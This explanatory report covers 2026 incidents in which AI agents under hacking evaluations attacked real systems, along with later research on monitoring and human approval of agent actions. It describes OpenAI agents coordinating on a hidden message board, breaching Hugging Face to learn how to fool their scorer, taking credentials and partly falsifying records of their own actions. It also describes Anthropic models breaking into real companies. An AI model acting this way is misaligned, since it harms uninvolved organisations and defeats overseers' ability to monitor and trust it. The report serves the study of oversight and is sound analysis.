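Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them left a request for help in an internal software store that all the agents used. Others found it and replied, and agents began using the store as a message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that the models had never solved.

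Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

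OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for answers online. It also found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access and credentials that might help the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of 533 agents already established on the board, over 90% joined in anyway, though a few refused on ethical grounds.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal systems. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

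OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged similar activity, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' traffic crashed the software store. The security team rebuilt it, incidentally erasing an earlier message board, and testing resumed. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the board. OpenAI connected its evaluation to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, when it contacted the company about exposed credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion four days earlier.

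Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These AI analysts made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, though the cases the investigators found were only small, obvious experiments. The message counts are still fairly reliable because the investigators had a copy of the board itself, but their account of the agents' motives depends more on the AI analysts.

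OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded its safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether similar incidents had happened before. It could redact non-public information, though the investigators say they marked any redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

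In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. A mistake in the set-up, which an outside company had built, left the connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database of real records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
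| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository; 15 outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | Kept insisting that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

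In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had believed what they were told. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies given the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

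The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because the model continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic reran it.

These incidents were narrower than OpenAI's. Each run involved one agent working alone on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident periods. METR should therefore be able to look for a wider pattern, which OpenAI's terms didn't allow.

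### What the earlier tests had missed

The developers already knew that these models could hack, and were testing how well they could do it. Anthropic's models didn't need much skill, since they got in through weak passwords and unprotected pages. It would not have helped here to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm.

Evaluators also had some evidence of propensity. In June METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested, and Anthropic's system cards had described milder forms of the recklessness that Mythos 5 showed. Nobody had measured how far the models would go. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real.

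METR had also thought in June OpenAI would probably notice any misbehaviour from Sol worse than what it had already caught. A few weeks later, OpenAI failed to notice hundreds of its agents attacking another company for days. Most of the agents ran on a different model, but the failure was in OpenAI's monitoring.

Standard evaluations gave almost no information about what many agents would do together, because they score each agent alone. On the message board, agents divided the work and shared their discoveries. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think even a single agent of similar ability, running for a very long time, would probably not have achieved some of the results. A company that judges an agent by its time horizon could therefore underestimate what a thousand copies can do if they find a way to communicate.

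OpenAI's training records contained better evidence. The company later reviewed them and found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the systems around a task had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. Regular reviews of training transcripts might have given a warning that no ability score could provide.

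Test conditions also mattered. Evaluators often turn safeguards off to see everything a model can do. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. The model was therefore far more dangerous in the test than it would have been in the product, though its underlying ability was the same.

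The organisations that the agents broke into had not agreed to take part in the tests, which harmed them even though developers run such tests to prevent harm. A hacking evaluation therefore needs at least as much oversight as ordinary use of the same model. Someone should check the network isolation before the test starts and monitor the agents while it runs. The agents also need clear limits and an acceptable way to give up on an impossible task.

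### Which responses followed an incident

| Response | Date in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops all its hacking evaluations | 23 July | Signs of the incidents in its own transcripts |
| OpenAI requires monitoring when models at Sol's level or above use tools in training or evaluations | August | The Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI extends monitoring to every use of Astra with tools | August | Astra's possible Critical hacking ability |
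| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | August | The incident and Astra's ability |
| Anthropic raises its risk rating for automated research from "very low" to "low" | August | Saturated tests and signs of faster research |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI runs frontier training without an internet connection | By November | Apparently the incidents |
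| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | The Hugging Face incident |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes both the September pause and the offline training. Few of the responses in the table depended on a test score alone, though Anthropic's higher rating had little to do with the break-ins.

OpenAI's thresholds were also a poor guide to the danger in July. Its framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and the company had not yet placed any model there. The research model that did most of the damage was about the same scale as Sol, and OpenAI had no plans to release it. The framework's strictest controls therefore didn't apply to that model.

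California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The warnings in May and June are relevant to that claim. A court could consider what OpenAI's staff knew and did without deciding whether the model had crossed a capability threshold.

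It is uncertain how well the new monitoring would handle another incident. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors, so this may overstate what they would have caught in July. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. Another Anthropic monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

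### How developers supervise agents at work

Most coding agents do ordinary programming, with their usual safeguards on and a person nominally in charge. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise such agents. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

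The developers set limits for the agent beforehand, planned the work with it and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it run. Most never looked at its reasoning while it worked, and those who did only skimmed it. The researchers suspect this was partly because the developers had broken the work into small jobs that finished quickly.

Most of the discussion was about reviewing finished code, which was hard because the developers hadn't written it and there was so much of it. After each correction they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. One developer approved every line, while another was happy to let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although METR had found in a 2025 comparison that code can pass its tests and still be unfit to merge.

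A sample of seventeen heavy users can't show how common these habits are, and the agents they used are out of date. Reading large amounts of unfamiliar code is probably a bigger problem now, because agents write much more of it.

Anthropic has usage data from far more people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, its coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.)

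Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32%, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted agents more from the start.

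The same study covered nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified 73% of the actions as having a person involved in some way and only 0.8% as irreversible. It classified each action in isolation, so it could easily have missed a safeguard elsewhere or misjudged the consequences.

Involving a person may not add much protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test how carefully people read the requests, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command.

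| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode, an automated check on each action | 937 (89%) |

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Adding the testers to the automated check would hardly have helped, because they caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a real database to lose. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Even so, the true figure would have to be several times higher for routine approval to count as a strong safeguard. A company that requires a person to approve every action shouldn't assume that the person will notice a dangerous one. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the automated check is better than constant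 approvals but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect how risky their work was. Because the sample contains only flagged sessions, it can't show how often such harm occurs in Claude Code as a whole.

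### Why incidents don't give a rate

The measured rate of break-ins depends on which runs are examined. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in about 23,500. Its wider search found seven among 481 million, or one in about 69 million. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

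These figures are compatible because they describe different situations. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had little reason or opportunity to attack anyone, while in the simulation it had both. A developer planning its next hacking test needs to know the rate for an agent that is stuck on its task and has an unexpected way out, and neither search provides that.

It is also unclear how to count what happened at Hugging Face. The 700 agents influenced one another, so they are not 700 independent examples of a model choosing to attack, but counting them as a single incident hides how readily most of them joined.

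Companies find incidents only if they look for them or a victim complains. Anthropic began looking after OpenAI's disclosure, and the first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins. The January incident stayed hidden until August. A developer that has reported no incidents may have had none or may not have looked.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To estimate how often incidents occur, companies would also have to count comparable runs in which nothing happened. If a company logged 3,000 independent runs in which a stuck agent could have reached the internet, and none did harm, it could be about 95% confident that the rate of harmful runs was below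 one in 1,000. If its search of the logs found no harmful runs but would have caught only half of them, it could rule out only rates above one in 500 with the same confidence.
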